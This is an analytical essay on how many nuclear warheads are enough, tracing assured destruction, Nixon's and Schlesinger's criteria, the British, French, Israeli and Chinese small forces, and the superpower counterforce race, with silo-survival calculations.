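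Assured destruction also drew a moral objection, a version of which McNamara had raised himself. In his "No Cities" speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962, he said that the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilians. Assured destruction then made the killing of civilians the official measure of whether American forces were adequate. The strategist Fred Iklé complained in 1973 that the policy rested on a readiness to kill hostages on a mass scale.

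The criterion did not oblige anyone to aim at cities first, and aiming elsewhere would have spared fewer people than the critics hoped. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that American retaliation for a surprise attack would kill 85 million Soviet citizens if aimed at cities and industry, and 21 million if aimed only at military targets. The military option would have killed 64 million fewer people, an enormous difference, but it would still have been a massacre. These points do not fully answer Iklé, because the policy still depended on a threat to do something that almost everyone would think monstrous.

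The objection that most influenced policy was that nobody would believe the threat in a small war. If the Soviet Union destroyed a few missile bases, an American president who responded by destroying Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American cities. President Nixon raised this problem with Congress in February 1970. His staff had been working on it since the previous summer, when the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* (1969) ordered a study of how well American forces could deter and respond to less than all-out attacks.

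McNamara testified in 1966 that nuclear weapons were essential for deterring large attacks but of limited use against lesser aggression, for which the country needed conventional forces. He had never claimed that 400 warheads would deter everything. A president who wants to fire ten missiles needs a plan for firing ten and a command system that still works afterwards, neither of which requires a bigger arsenal. The objection is a strong argument against having only a single all-out plan, but it does not show that 400 warheads were too few.

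### Nixon's strategic sufficiency

Nixon took office in January 1969 intending to negotiate with the Soviet Union over strategic arms. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Moscow would not accept American superiority in a treaty, and conservatives at home would object if he gave it up. Both could accept the word "sufficiency". On 24 June 1969 a one-page directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 16, defined it for planning purposes. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) lists four requirements, all concerning nuclear attacks on the United States, so the definition did not cover the defence of allies.

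The first requirement is high confidence that the American second-strike capability would deter an all-out surprise attack on the country's strategic forces. This is the assured destruction standard with the percentages removed. Removing them made the requirement harder to criticize as arbitrary, but also harder to use as a reason to refuse generals who wanted more missiles.

The next criterion was that the Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first in a crisis. A state could have enough surviving warheads to retaliate and still fail this test if so many of its other weapons were exposed that the enemy would gain much by shooting first. In principle, there is still a limit to the forces this test requires, because a government can hide or disperse its weapons instead of matching its rival's numbers.

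The third requirement was relative. The United States was to deny the Soviet Union the ability to cause "significantly more deaths and industrial damage" in America than the Soviet Union would suffer. Under McNamara's criterion, 68 million Soviet deaths were enough however many Americans died, whereas under Nixon's the number required rose with every improvement in Soviet forces.

McNamara's figures from 1964 show how hard this test could be to meet. The 200 largest American cities held 65 percent of the country's population, while the 200 largest Soviet cities held only 30 percent of the Soviet population, so the United States was much easier to hurt. In his tables, 100 Soviet warheads would kill 88 million Americans, and the United States would have had to deliver roughly 700 warheads to kill as many Soviet citizens. Two hundred Soviet warheads would kill 116 million Americans, and the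 United States would have needed nearly 1,600 to match that toll. He assumed that Soviet warheads were ten times as powerful, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but he attributed the high American toll mainly to the size of the cities. The United States had no realistic chance of matching losses by retaliation alone. It would have had to reduce its own losses, with missile defences or by destroying Soviet missiles before launch.

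In May 1969 the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, sent Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, a memorandum on the administration's review of strategy. According to the covering note to the Department of Defense's *National Security Study Memorandum 3* (1969), the memorandum said that a major damage-limiting programme was not feasible, given the likely Soviet reactions. Five weeks later the directive included the relative test anyway. The word "significantly" gave officials some leeway, and Nixon had adopted the criteria only pending further studies. Even so, the directive made the definition of sufficiency depend partly on the Soviet Union.

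The last requirement was defences that would keep damage from small attacks or accidental launches low. McNamara had also thought a light defence feasible, mainly against the few missiles China might have by the mid-1970s. The accidental launch of a single missile would remain a threat of the same size, but China could build more missiles, so a defence that was sufficient against China in one decade might not be in the next.

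### Schlesinger and essential equivalence

The directive compared what the two countries would lose in a war, but Nixon was also interested in how their forces looked in peacetime. The White House's *U.S. Military Posture Review* (February 1969) had ordered an analysis of how Soviet leaders saw the strategic balance. James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, turned this concern into a requirement. In his annual report of March 1974, he called for "essential equivalence" between American and Soviet strategic forces, and his department also planned more limited nuclear options and better counterforce weapons.

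Schlesinger accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union both had secure second-strike forces, but he was concerned about what others would conclude from a visible imbalance. If the Soviet Union had many more missiles, or missiles that could lift far heavier warheads, Soviet leaders might take more risks in a crisis. Allies might doubt American protection, and governments that knew little about nuclear strategy might side with whichever country seemed to be ahead. He therefore concluded that the United States had to be visibly equal to its strongest competitor.

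But this reasoning partly creates the beliefs it responds to. Foreign governments learned partly from Washington which numbers mattered, so a defense secretary who announced that heavier missiles were a political advantage made it more likely that they would become one. Still, an American official could not assume that Moscow or Bonn shared McNamara's indifference to numbers above 400. If a larger arsenal did make a Soviet leader bolder, his boldness would be dangerous even if he had misunderstood the damage tables.

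Essential equivalence was a more modest standard than superiority, since it let the United States stop wherever the Soviet Union stopped. But it set no fixed level of forces that would be enough, and officials could not calculate one by studying Soviet cities. They first had to decide what to compare. In 1974 the Soviet Union led in the number of missiles and the weight they could carry, while the United States led in warheads, accuracy and long-range bombers. Schlesinger did not ask for a match in every category, so how much was enough now depended partly on which differences other governments noticed.

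## Small nuclear forces and China's buildup

While American officials came to compare their forces with the Soviet Union's, four other states kept a few hundred warheads or fewer and did not try to match anyone. Strategists call this posture minimum deterrence. It relies on a small force that can do limited but unacceptable damage, and it requires much less destruction than assured destruction did. British planners thought at one point that destroying five cities might be enough, whereas McNamara wanted to be able to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population. But owning a bomb is not enough, because the force still has to survive an attack and get through the attacker's defences.

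These small forces are the best available test of whether a sufficiency point exists in practice. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 6,000 warheads in the mid-1960s to about 40,000 in 1986, but neither Britain nor France ever had many more than 500 in that period. Unless both governments were reckless or short of money, most of the Soviet increase did not matter to them.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, France 290 and Israel 90. Britain has about 225, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The United States and Russia still own 83 percent of the world's usable warheads.

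### Britain's Moscow criterion

In the late 1950s JIGSAW, a study group of the three British armed services, tried to work out how many warheads would make the Soviet Union "break down" as a functioning country. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie 2013), a history that an anti-nuclear campaigner wrote from government files, reports that the group's answers ranged from 100 or 200 one-megaton warheads to 17,670. Another committee picked 40 cities as targets, but its chairman thought this number arbitrary and proposed 10. The Royal Air Force thought 10 too few, the Treasury wanted a low number to save money, and ministers chose 15.

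In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union, and that losing only the five largest, including Moscow, would put Soviet leaders "at an unacceptable disadvantage in relation to the United States". The five-city standard became known as the Moscow criterion, and a single Polaris missile submarine could meet it. This threshold was very low, and it depended partly on a third country, the United States. Losing five cities would not have ended the Soviet Union as a society, but it would have left it weakened and facing an undamaged America.

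The Soviet Union then built missile defences around Moscow. In 1972 British officials responded by changing the criterion to require a force that could penetrate those defences. They reasoned that the Soviet government had defended what it valued most. Britain spent the 1970s developing Chevaline, an upgrade meant to get Polaris warheads past the interceptors. Between 1976 and 1982 the navy could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only with two submarines at sea. When only one was at sea, the plan was to target five or ten undefended cities instead.

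If threatening undefended cities was enough to deter the Soviet Union in the weeks when only one submarine was on patrol, it is hard to see why Britain also had to be able to destroy Moscow. David Owen, the British foreign secretary, made roughly this argument in 1977 and proposed that the ability to kill one million people would be enough. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, thought that figure about ten times too low. An official study in 1978 offered several standards, including the ability to destroy the Soviet command bunkers, to hit four cities including Moscow, to hit ten cities excluding Moscow, or to land one warhead on each of 30 targets. It called all of them adequate. The navy had already decided in 1977 that it wanted the American Trident missile.

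Quinlan later admitted that officials had mostly looked at what the existing or planned force could do and then asked whether that was enough. So Britain did not first calculate how large a force it needed and then build up to it. But the officials disagreed about whether to have one or two submarines at sea and four or five in the fleet, while the Soviet Union was adding warheads by the thousand. They plainly did not think Britain had to match each Soviet addition.

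In 2010 the British government planned to reduce its warhead ceiling from 225 to 180 by the mid-2020s. The UK government's *Integrated review of security defence development and foreign policy 2021* raised it to 260, citing "technological and doctrinal threats". King's College London's *The UK nuclear warhead stockpile* puts the rise at about 45 percent, which is correct relative to the planned 180, but the rise from the old ceiling of 225 is only 16 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, deferment and continuous at-sea deterrence* suggests that the government wanted more warheads ready for use.

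According to RUSI's *Going Ballistic*, ministers also dropped the public limits of 120 operational warheads and 40 warheads on the submarine at sea. The UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrent National Endeavour* (2026) still calls the force a minimum deterrent, but outsiders now have less information to judge that claim.

### France and the weak deterring the strong

French strategists describe their doctrine as *du faible au fort*, the weak deterring the strong. General Pierre Gallois, its best-known early theorist, argued that France had only to threaten more damage than France was worth to a conqueror. The Soviet Union might accept terrible losses to defeat the United States, but it would not accept them to occupy France. The Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013), an analysis by British officials and not a statement of policy, used similar reasoning. The damage needed to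 deter an aggressor would depend on how badly it wanted to attack, not on the size of its forces. If this is right, N in the threshold formula is smaller for a medium power than for a superpower, and it does not change when the rival buys more missiles.

France cut its arsenal from more than 540 warheads in the early 1990s to fewer than 300 from 2008, and President Nicolas Sarkozy set a ceiling of 300. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of warheads and ended publication of the total (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). He cited improvements in competitors' defences, the emergence of regional powers, the possibility that adversaries would act together, and proliferation. He denied that France was joining an arms race, arguing that it did not need an arsenal as large as anyone else's so long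 as any attacker, or combination of attackers, was certain to suffer damage from which it would not recover.

Better defences are a sound reason to add some warheads, since fewer would get through. The French defence ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* describes the size of the arsenal as changing by nature (*évolutif par nature*) while always remaining sufficient. That is consistent with the old doctrine, but without a published number it could justify an arsenal of almost any size.

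Macron was also addressing allies. He offered "forward deterrence", under which France may send nuclear-capable aircraft to partner countries for limited periods, but only the French president can decide to use nuclear weapons. Germany, Poland and several other countries agreed to take part. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* concedes that the existing 290 warheads might have been enough to deter an adversary, but argues that allies used to American ideas of deterrence needed to see a larger force. Schlesinger had a similar worry in 1974 about what allies would conclude from a visible imbalance. The original French argument is also weaker when applied to defending allies, because Warsaw poses the same problem for France that West Berlin posed for the United States, and extra warheads do little to solve it.

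### Israel's undeclared force

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no official criterion. Most outside analysts assume the weapons are a last resort against the destruction of the state. Kristensen and Korda think the stockpile stayed at about 90 warheads in 2025. They also report heavier construction at the nuclear centre near Dimona, which might be a new reactor for making plutonium. A new reactor could replace the existing one, which dates from the early 1960s, so it would not necessarily mean a bigger arsenal.

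None of Israel's enemies has nuclear weapons, which makes it far easier for a small Israeli force to survive. That force has not prevented conventional attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973 to recover land that Israel had occupied, Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, and Iran did so in 2024 and 2025. Having 900 warheads instead of 90 would probably not have stopped these attacks, because none of the attackers expected a nuclear reply to them. Israel is therefore reasonable evidence that the value of additional warheads levels off, but weak evidence about the number at which this happens, since nobody outside the Israeli government knows how many it considers enough.

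### China's small retaliatory force

China is a harder test, because after its break with the Soviet Union around 1960 it faced both superpowers without a nuclear-armed ally. It tested a bomb in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For more than 50 years it expanded its arsenal slowly and stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, recall that American intelligence repeatedly forecast a larger arsenal than China built. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted over 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

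Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, in a 2015 article in International Security, described China's strategy as assured retaliation. Chinese leaders wanted enough weapons to survive a first strike and hit back, and did not seek to match the American arsenal. Cunningham and Fravel expected China to expand its arsenal modestly in response to better American missile defences and conventional missiles. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist who modelled an American first strike in the same journal in 2020, doubted that retaliation was assured. He argued that the deterrent rested on first-strike uncertainty, meaning that no American president could be confident of destroying every Chinese missile.

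The two descriptions differ on how large a force is enough. Assured retaliation requires a known number of weapons to survive a first strike. First-strike uncertainty can work with very few missiles, as long as the attacker doubts it could prevent retaliation, but those doubts shrink as the attacker gets better satellites, more accurate missiles and more interceptors. If Wu was right, China's deterrent was cheap, but whether it was adequate depended heavily on American technology.

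China's expansion since then has been large. In March 2020 it began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos in the mountains for an older liquid-fuelled missile, the DF-5. The stockpile has roughly tripled, to about 620 warheads. SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists both publish that figure, but their estimates are not fully independent, because Kristensen and Korda worked on both.

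The current number of Chinese warheads is also uncertain. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated the stockpile in the low 600s, with slower production than before. Kristensen and colleagues can reach 600 from the launchers they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but they found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. China could have loaded the missiles between satellite passes, and even a loaded missile may have no warhead on it in peacetime.

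Forecasts of China's stockpile are even less certain. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It once projected about 1,500 by 2035, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that this figure has not appeared in the Pentagon's reports since 2022. The British government expects the stockpile to more than double by 2035. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads and would need to produce more material to build many more than that. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present American stockpile, although China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

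### Why China is building

China's official policy is to keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". The government has never defined that level and has barely acknowledged the silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues think China probably had several motives for building them.

Fear of an American attack explains the silo fields well. They lie deeper inland than nearly all of China's other intercontinental missile bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to use warheads on each one, including any that were empty. Most outside analysts think each missile carries a single warhead, although China has had the technology to fit several since the early 1980s. A planner who intended to strike first would probably have fitted more than one. China is building an early-warning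 system and has practised launching its missiles before incoming ones arrive. Having more missiles would also help against American missile defences.

Kristensen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that China could already count on some retaliation, because it can hide mobile launchers in tunnels across vast mountain ranges. But if only a few missiles survived, too few might get through American missile defences. In January 2025, President Donald Trump announced a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome. Work on the silos had begun almost five years earlier, so Golden Dome cannot have caused it, but it gives Chinese planners a reason to continue.

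Some American officials suspect that China wants to threaten nuclear escalation more credibly so that the United States might stay out of a conventional war, most likely over Taiwan. The best evidence for this comes from shorter-range weapons. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them. The Pentagon thinks that China is probably seeking warheads below 10 kilotons, which would suit the DF-26. China would not need small, accurate warheads to threaten American cities. However, most DF-26s probably have conventional missions, and China's interest in smaller warheads is an American inference.

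China's intent cannot be inferred from the silos alone, because a force that is certain to survive makes China safer from attack and also makes it less dangerous for China to start a conventional war. Kristensen and colleagues add that a more secure Chinese government might be less likely to overreact in a crisis.

Status is a weaker explanation. China showed off new missiles at a parade in September 2025, and its leaders want a world-class military. But a government building mainly for prestige would probably publicise its largest project, and China gives no figures for its arsenal. Bureaucratic interests are another possible explanation. The Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, and its suppliers have grown with the programme. CNN found that missile production sites and other sites connected to the force had expanded by 21 million square feet since early 2020. An anti-corruption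 investigation removed the force's commander in 2023, and American intelligence reported silo lids that did not work properly. This shows that people profited from the buildup, but not that they persuaded Xi Jinping to order it.

The silo fields seem mainly meant to protect China's ability to retaliate, while the DF-26 is easier to explain as preparation for a regional war. Unlike the force needed for retaliation, the regional force may have no fixed limit, because the weapons China wants for it will depend on what the United States keeps in the region. If the stockpile kept growing past 1,500 warheads towards the American total, or if China put several warheads on each silo missile, the defensive explanation for the silos would be much harder to believe.

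### A threshold that moves

Britain, France and China all enlarged their nuclear forces, or planned to, without trying to match a rival warhead for warhead. They mostly wanted to preserve the damage they could inflict, not because they thought deterrence required more. British officials in 1972 and Macron in 2026 feared that fewer warheads would get through a rival's defences. Chinese planners probably feared this too, and also that fewer would survive an attack. France also took on a larger role in protecting its allies. A country can therefore have enough warheads without matching its rival, but how many is enough can change with the rival's defences and targeting and with the country's own alliances.

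A sufficiency point is supposed to hold whatever the rival does within its means, so it matters how far the point moves. Britain's extra 35 warheads above its old ceiling hardly challenge that idea. China's extra 400 are more of a problem, because they suggest that a force of 200 was sufficient only while American sensors, missiles and interceptors stayed below a certain standard.

The change can also affect other countries. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that American concern about whether the US arsenal is sufficient, given China's buildup, is one obstacle to extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Macron mentioned Golden Dome alongside the Russian and Chinese defences that he wanted French warheads to overcome. American defences aimed at other countries may therefore encourage rival defences,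 which raise the number of warheads France needs.

### Allies, geography and money

One objection is that small nuclear forces were enough only because another country had a large one. In the Cold War, as SIPRI points out, NATO's nuclear target list had more than 18,500 entries, while Britain's own plan centred on Moscow. Britain also relied on American missile technology, and its five-city criterion assumed an intact United States. The Cabinet Office found that some of the systems it examined could help to deter a large, well-defended state only alongside nuclear-armed allies. France was also protected by the NATO armies between it and the Soviet Union, and China by its mountains.

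This is a good explanation of why the numbers were so low, but it does not show that the forces were useless alone. A British government text from about 1980, held by the National Security Archive, argued for an independent force because Soviet leaders might doubt that the United States would act. It called the damage that Britain or France could do "in absolute terms immense". China is also harder to explain with this objection, because it had no American or Soviet protection for most of the period and still stopped at around 200 warheads. Mountains make missiles harder to find, but they do not explain why China could ignore tens of thousands of additional superpower warheads.

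Money is the more serious alternative explanation. A state that stops building because it cannot afford more has not reached a sufficiency point. China was poor while its arsenal was small and began to build quickly once it was rich, and British governments argued about the cost of every submarine. But cost does not explain why France, which had already paid for its warheads, gave up nearly half of them after the Cold War while its main rival still had thousands.

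## Why the superpowers kept racing after both could retaliate

In a Princeton dissertation, Milne (2017) dates a technically durable nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union to the early or middle 1960s. Both kept building weapons for another twenty years or more, while Britain, France and China managed for decades with a few hundred warheads or fewer. This buildup is the hardest fact to explain for anyone who thinks nuclear weapons have a sufficiency point, because by then neither superpower should have had much left to gain.

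### Larger arsenals and more accurate ones

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet stockpile grew until 1986, when the Carnegie Endowment (2005) estimates it exceeded 40,700. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that countries have built about 125,000 warheads since 1945, 97 percent of them by the two superpowers.

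Lieber and Press, in a 2006 article in Foreign Affairs, argue that once Soviet retaliation became secure, the United States spent the rest of the Cold War trying to escape mutual vulnerability. It aimed more precise weapons at Soviet missiles and command systems, invested in missile defence and sent submarines to follow Soviet ones. The American arsenal did peak at about the time Soviet retaliation became secure. Its total explosive power had also been falling since the mid-1960s, as the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) records, and the average warhead shrank from over a megaton to about 200 kilotons. But the smaller warheads were also more accurate, so these declines do not necessarily show that Washington had recognised a sufficiency point.

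Accuracy matters so much because a missile silo is a small, hard target. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads land. A standard approximation for the chance of destroying a silo is

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)^2)

where C is the circular error probable and R is the distance at which the warhead can destroy the silo. If R and C are equal, p is 50 percent. Halving C raises it to 94 percent. R grows only with the cube root of explosive power, so getting the same improvement from a bigger bomb would take one eight times as powerful. A country could therefore make its warheads smaller and still become a much greater threat to its rival's silos.

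The superpowers also put several warheads on each missile and aimed them at different targets. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, were partly an answer to missile defence. The National Security Archive describes the danger of a spiral in which nationwide defences would lead each side to add warheads to get through them, and the added warheads would create pressure for more interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 held defences to a very low level, but it did not limit multiple warheads, which were just as useful against the other side's missile silos.

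The American navy hunted Soviet missile submarines. The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse* explains that satellites spotted submarines preparing to sail, seabed listening devices tracked them as they left, and American attack submarines then tried to follow them on patrol. On 17 March 1978, USS Batfish, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted one in the Norwegian Sea.

The Soviet Union was racing too. By 1975 it had deployed the SS-18, a heavy missile that could destroy American silos, and it kept its missile defences around Moscow.

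### How many missiles survive a first strike

The earlier silo example follows a general formula. If an attacker aims k warheads at each of N silos, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying its target, the expected number of surviving silos is

N(1 − p)^k

For 1,000 silos, the size of the American Minuteman force, the results are as follows.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Survivors if p = 0.8 | Survivors if p = 0.9 |
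|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 8 | 1 |

An attacker gets diminishing returns from adding warheads. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and there are 1,000 silos, the first thousand warheads destroy 800 silos, the next thousand destroy 160 and the last thousand destroy only 32. Better accuracy cannot fully solve this problem, because a missile that breaks down one time in ten cannot have more than a 90% chance of destroying its target.

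An attacker that would leave an average of ten silos intact is very unlikely to destroy them all. With two warheads per silo and p at 0.9, the chance of destroying all 1,000 silos is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With only 20 silos, the chance would be 82 percent. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that an American attack would destroy all of China's silo missiles that could reach American cities, of which China then had about 20.

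By putting several warheads on each missile, MIRVs made it more practical to attack an opponent's missile silos. With one warhead per missile, aiming two warheads at each of 1,000 silos takes 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attack could destroy. With three warheads per missile, it takes 667. An attacker could then destroy more missiles than it fired, which gave each side a reason to worry about the other's MIRVs even if the number of missiles stayed the same.

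The formula assumes that every warhead succeeds or fails independently. If both warheads aimed at a silo travel on the same missile, and the only possible failure is a breakdown of that missile, the second warhead adds nothing. With p at 0.8, 200 silos survive instead of 40. Planners can avoid this by using warheads from different missiles, but they cannot rule out an error that affects the whole attack, such as a flaw in the guidance system. If p is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, the expected number of survivors is 50, but there is an even chance that p is 0.7 and about 90 survive. The calculation also assumes that the victim does not launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

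If the rival also has ten submarines that the attacker cannot locate, each with 16 single-warhead missiles, 200 missiles survive when p is 0.8 and 170 when p is 0.9. The better accuracy still reduces the number of surviving silos by three-quarters, but it reduces the total number of surviving missiles by only 15 percent. To come close to disarming its rival, the attacker must also find the submarines and sink them at about the same time as it hits the silos. If it sinks nine out of ten and p is 0.9, 26 missiles survive.

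Twenty-six missiles could still do appalling damage. Glaser and Fetter cite an estimate that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill 20 percent of the American population when fires are counted as well as blast. They add that ten 200-kiloton warheads on the ten largest cities would practically end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of American output.

### Whether retaliation was as secure as people thought

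The superpowers may have kept racing because they could not take their ability to retaliate for granted. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence became very good at tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, so second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired the research but expected critics to object to how often it relied on words like "likely" and "could have".

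Lieber and Press argue more broadly in their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that nuclear stalemate is hard to reach and may not last, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, published the same year, focuses on American policy from 1969 to 1979. He calls the balance "delicate", meaning that small technical changes could create great uncertainty about how a war would end.

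Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, debate Green's evidence. A former senior intelligence official told Green that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea on command. That is one unnamed person's recollection, and the Batfish patrol shows only that the navy could follow one submarine, which is much easier than following all of them at once. A 1972 National Security Council analysis found that improvements to Minuteman might leave only 35 Soviet intercontinental missiles after an American attack, though it may not have counted missiles on submarines. In 1976 State Department officials expected the planned MX missile to let an American first strike destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads by the mid-1980s, which they called "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike".

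The Soviet strategic arsenal eventually exceeded 10,000 warheads. Even a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would have left about 1,000, well over twice McNamara's benchmark of 400. Some of the surviving warheads might never have received an order to launch, because the United States also planned to attack Soviet command systems, but an American president still could not have counted on a tolerable outcome.

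Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory that mutual vulnerability makes nuclear competition pointless, reviewed Green's book for the roundtable. He conceded that Soviet submarines had been more vulnerable than the public literature recognised, and that Soviet leaders probably had reason to doubt their future ability to retaliate. But the submarines were most vulnerable while the Soviet silos were still hard to destroy. If each American warhead had only a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, firing two at each of 1,000 silos would have left 250 missiles, even if the Soviet Union had lost every submarine. Green accepts that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War.

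The Soviet Union could also repair the weakness. The U.S. Naval Institute (1985) noted that the country had traditionally kept about three-quarters of its strategic striking power on land-based missiles. As American weapons became better at destroying silos, the Soviets turned to mobile missiles and new types of submarine. This was expensive, but it is what a government would do to keep a sufficient force rather than to overtake its rival.

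Insecurity explains the American buildup less well. Green found that American missile submarines were highly survivable and faced no known future threat. American silos and bombers had weaknesses, but Glaser points out that an attack timed to destroy one would have given the other warning. The United States could have protected its ability to retaliate with much less effort than it put into threatening Soviet missiles.

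In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press argue that retaliatory forces have become more vulnerable since the Cold War. Hardened silos offer less protection as warheads become more accurate, and concealment offers less as sensors improve, a trend that AI may accelerate. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, reply that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for applying this judgment to American submarines. This exception matters because a country with even one secure part of its force can tolerate considerable vulnerability in the rest.

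### What superiority was supposed to buy

Green argues that an advantage can be useful long before it allows a disarming strike. Albert Wohlstetter had argued in 1959 that a retaliatory force must meet six requirements, including surviving the attack and penetrating the enemy's defences, and that meeting only some of them is useless. Green disagrees, and argues that partial success can help an attacker too. An attacker that learns to find submarines has solved only part of its problem, but its rival must still spend money on quieter submarines. The attacker's allies may also feel better protected, and the rival may become more cautious because it is unsure what else it has missed. Green shows that Henry Kissinger, for one, expected better counterforce weapons to reassure NATO and divert Soviet defence spending.

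Matthew Kroenig makes a stronger claim for superiority in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He sees a nuclear crisis as a contest in risk-taking, in which the side that would suffer less in a war can accept more risk. Suppose a leader will accept a probability r of war as long as r × C is less than V, where C is the harm the war would do and V is the value of what is at stake. If the leader values the stake at 1.2 million lives and a war would kill 120 million of the country's people, the leader will accept a risk of up to 1 percent. If counterforce strikes and defences cut the deaths to 40 million, the limit rises to 3 percent.

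So an advantage can matter in theory even when both sides would suffer terribly, but only if leaders can tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk during a crisis and the rival believes they are acting on the difference. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor as secretary of defense, claimed much more than Kroenig's logic requires. Glaser and Fetter quote a memorandum in which he told President Johnson that if the United States could reduce its deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter ask what an American leader would do at the risk of losing 10 to 40 million people that he would not do at the risk of losing 120 million, and it is hard to think of anything.

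Fiona Cunningham, in her review of Green, adds that American leaders never explained how a better arsenal would give them leverage in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities. Green replies that most of the benefits he describes arise in peacetime and do not depend on winning a crisis. His documents are good evidence that officials believed in those benefits, but much weaker evidence that the benefits were worth the money. McGinnis-Welsh, an American air force major, warns in a critique of Kroenig, *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, that pursuing superiority could restart an arms race that the United States could not sustain.

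### Whether leaders misunderstood their position

Robert Jervis thought the policy was a mistake. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that officials kept treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones. He later wrote that mutual vulnerability was a fact rather than a policy, so the United States could not escape it by changing its doctrine.

Green's own documents partly support Jervis. Glaser notes that officials under Nixon and Ford rarely asked how many Soviet weapons would survive an American attack, or how the Soviet Union might respond during the years needed to deploy a new missile. They treated Soviet counterforce weapons as a sign that Moscow rejected mutual vulnerability, although the United States led in such weapons. In Green's defence, busy officials do not write down every step of their reasoning, many of the best assessments are still secret, and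 an explicit plan to undermine Soviet retaliation would probably have leaked and failed in Congress.

American leaders knew that the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, and Green reports that many of them said so bluntly. The Carter administration took office in 1977 sympathetic to a policy based on retaliation, yet within about a year it was improving counterforce weapons. Officials seem to have accepted that both countries were vulnerable at the time, but not that this was permanent or that nothing could be gained while it lasted. The armed services and industry may also have pressed them to build more weapons, though Green found less sign of this than earlier writers had assumed.

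### Whether limiting damage was worth attempting

Some officials wanted counterforce weapons less for bargaining than because destroying Soviet missiles before launch might save American lives if war came. This aim is called damage limitation, and missile defence and civil defence can also serve it. Glaser and Fetter stress that it has a different threshold from deterrence. The prospect of losing a single city would deter a leader from almost anything, but a leader who believes that a massive attack is already coming has to choose between waiting, which risks suffering the full attack, and striking first, which guarantees a smaller one. A war that killed 40 million Americans would be far better than one that killed 120 million.

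Damage limitation has no natural stopping point until the rival has no warheads left, because each additional warhead destroyed might save a city. But the diminishing returns that make extra warheads nearly useless for retaliation also reduce the benefit of destroying them. If the rival has 10,000 warheads, destroying the first several thousand saves few lives, since the rest can still destroy most of what is worth attacking. The effort starts to make a substantial difference only when a few hundred warheads or fewer survive, and the Soviet Union could afford enough warheads to stay above that number.

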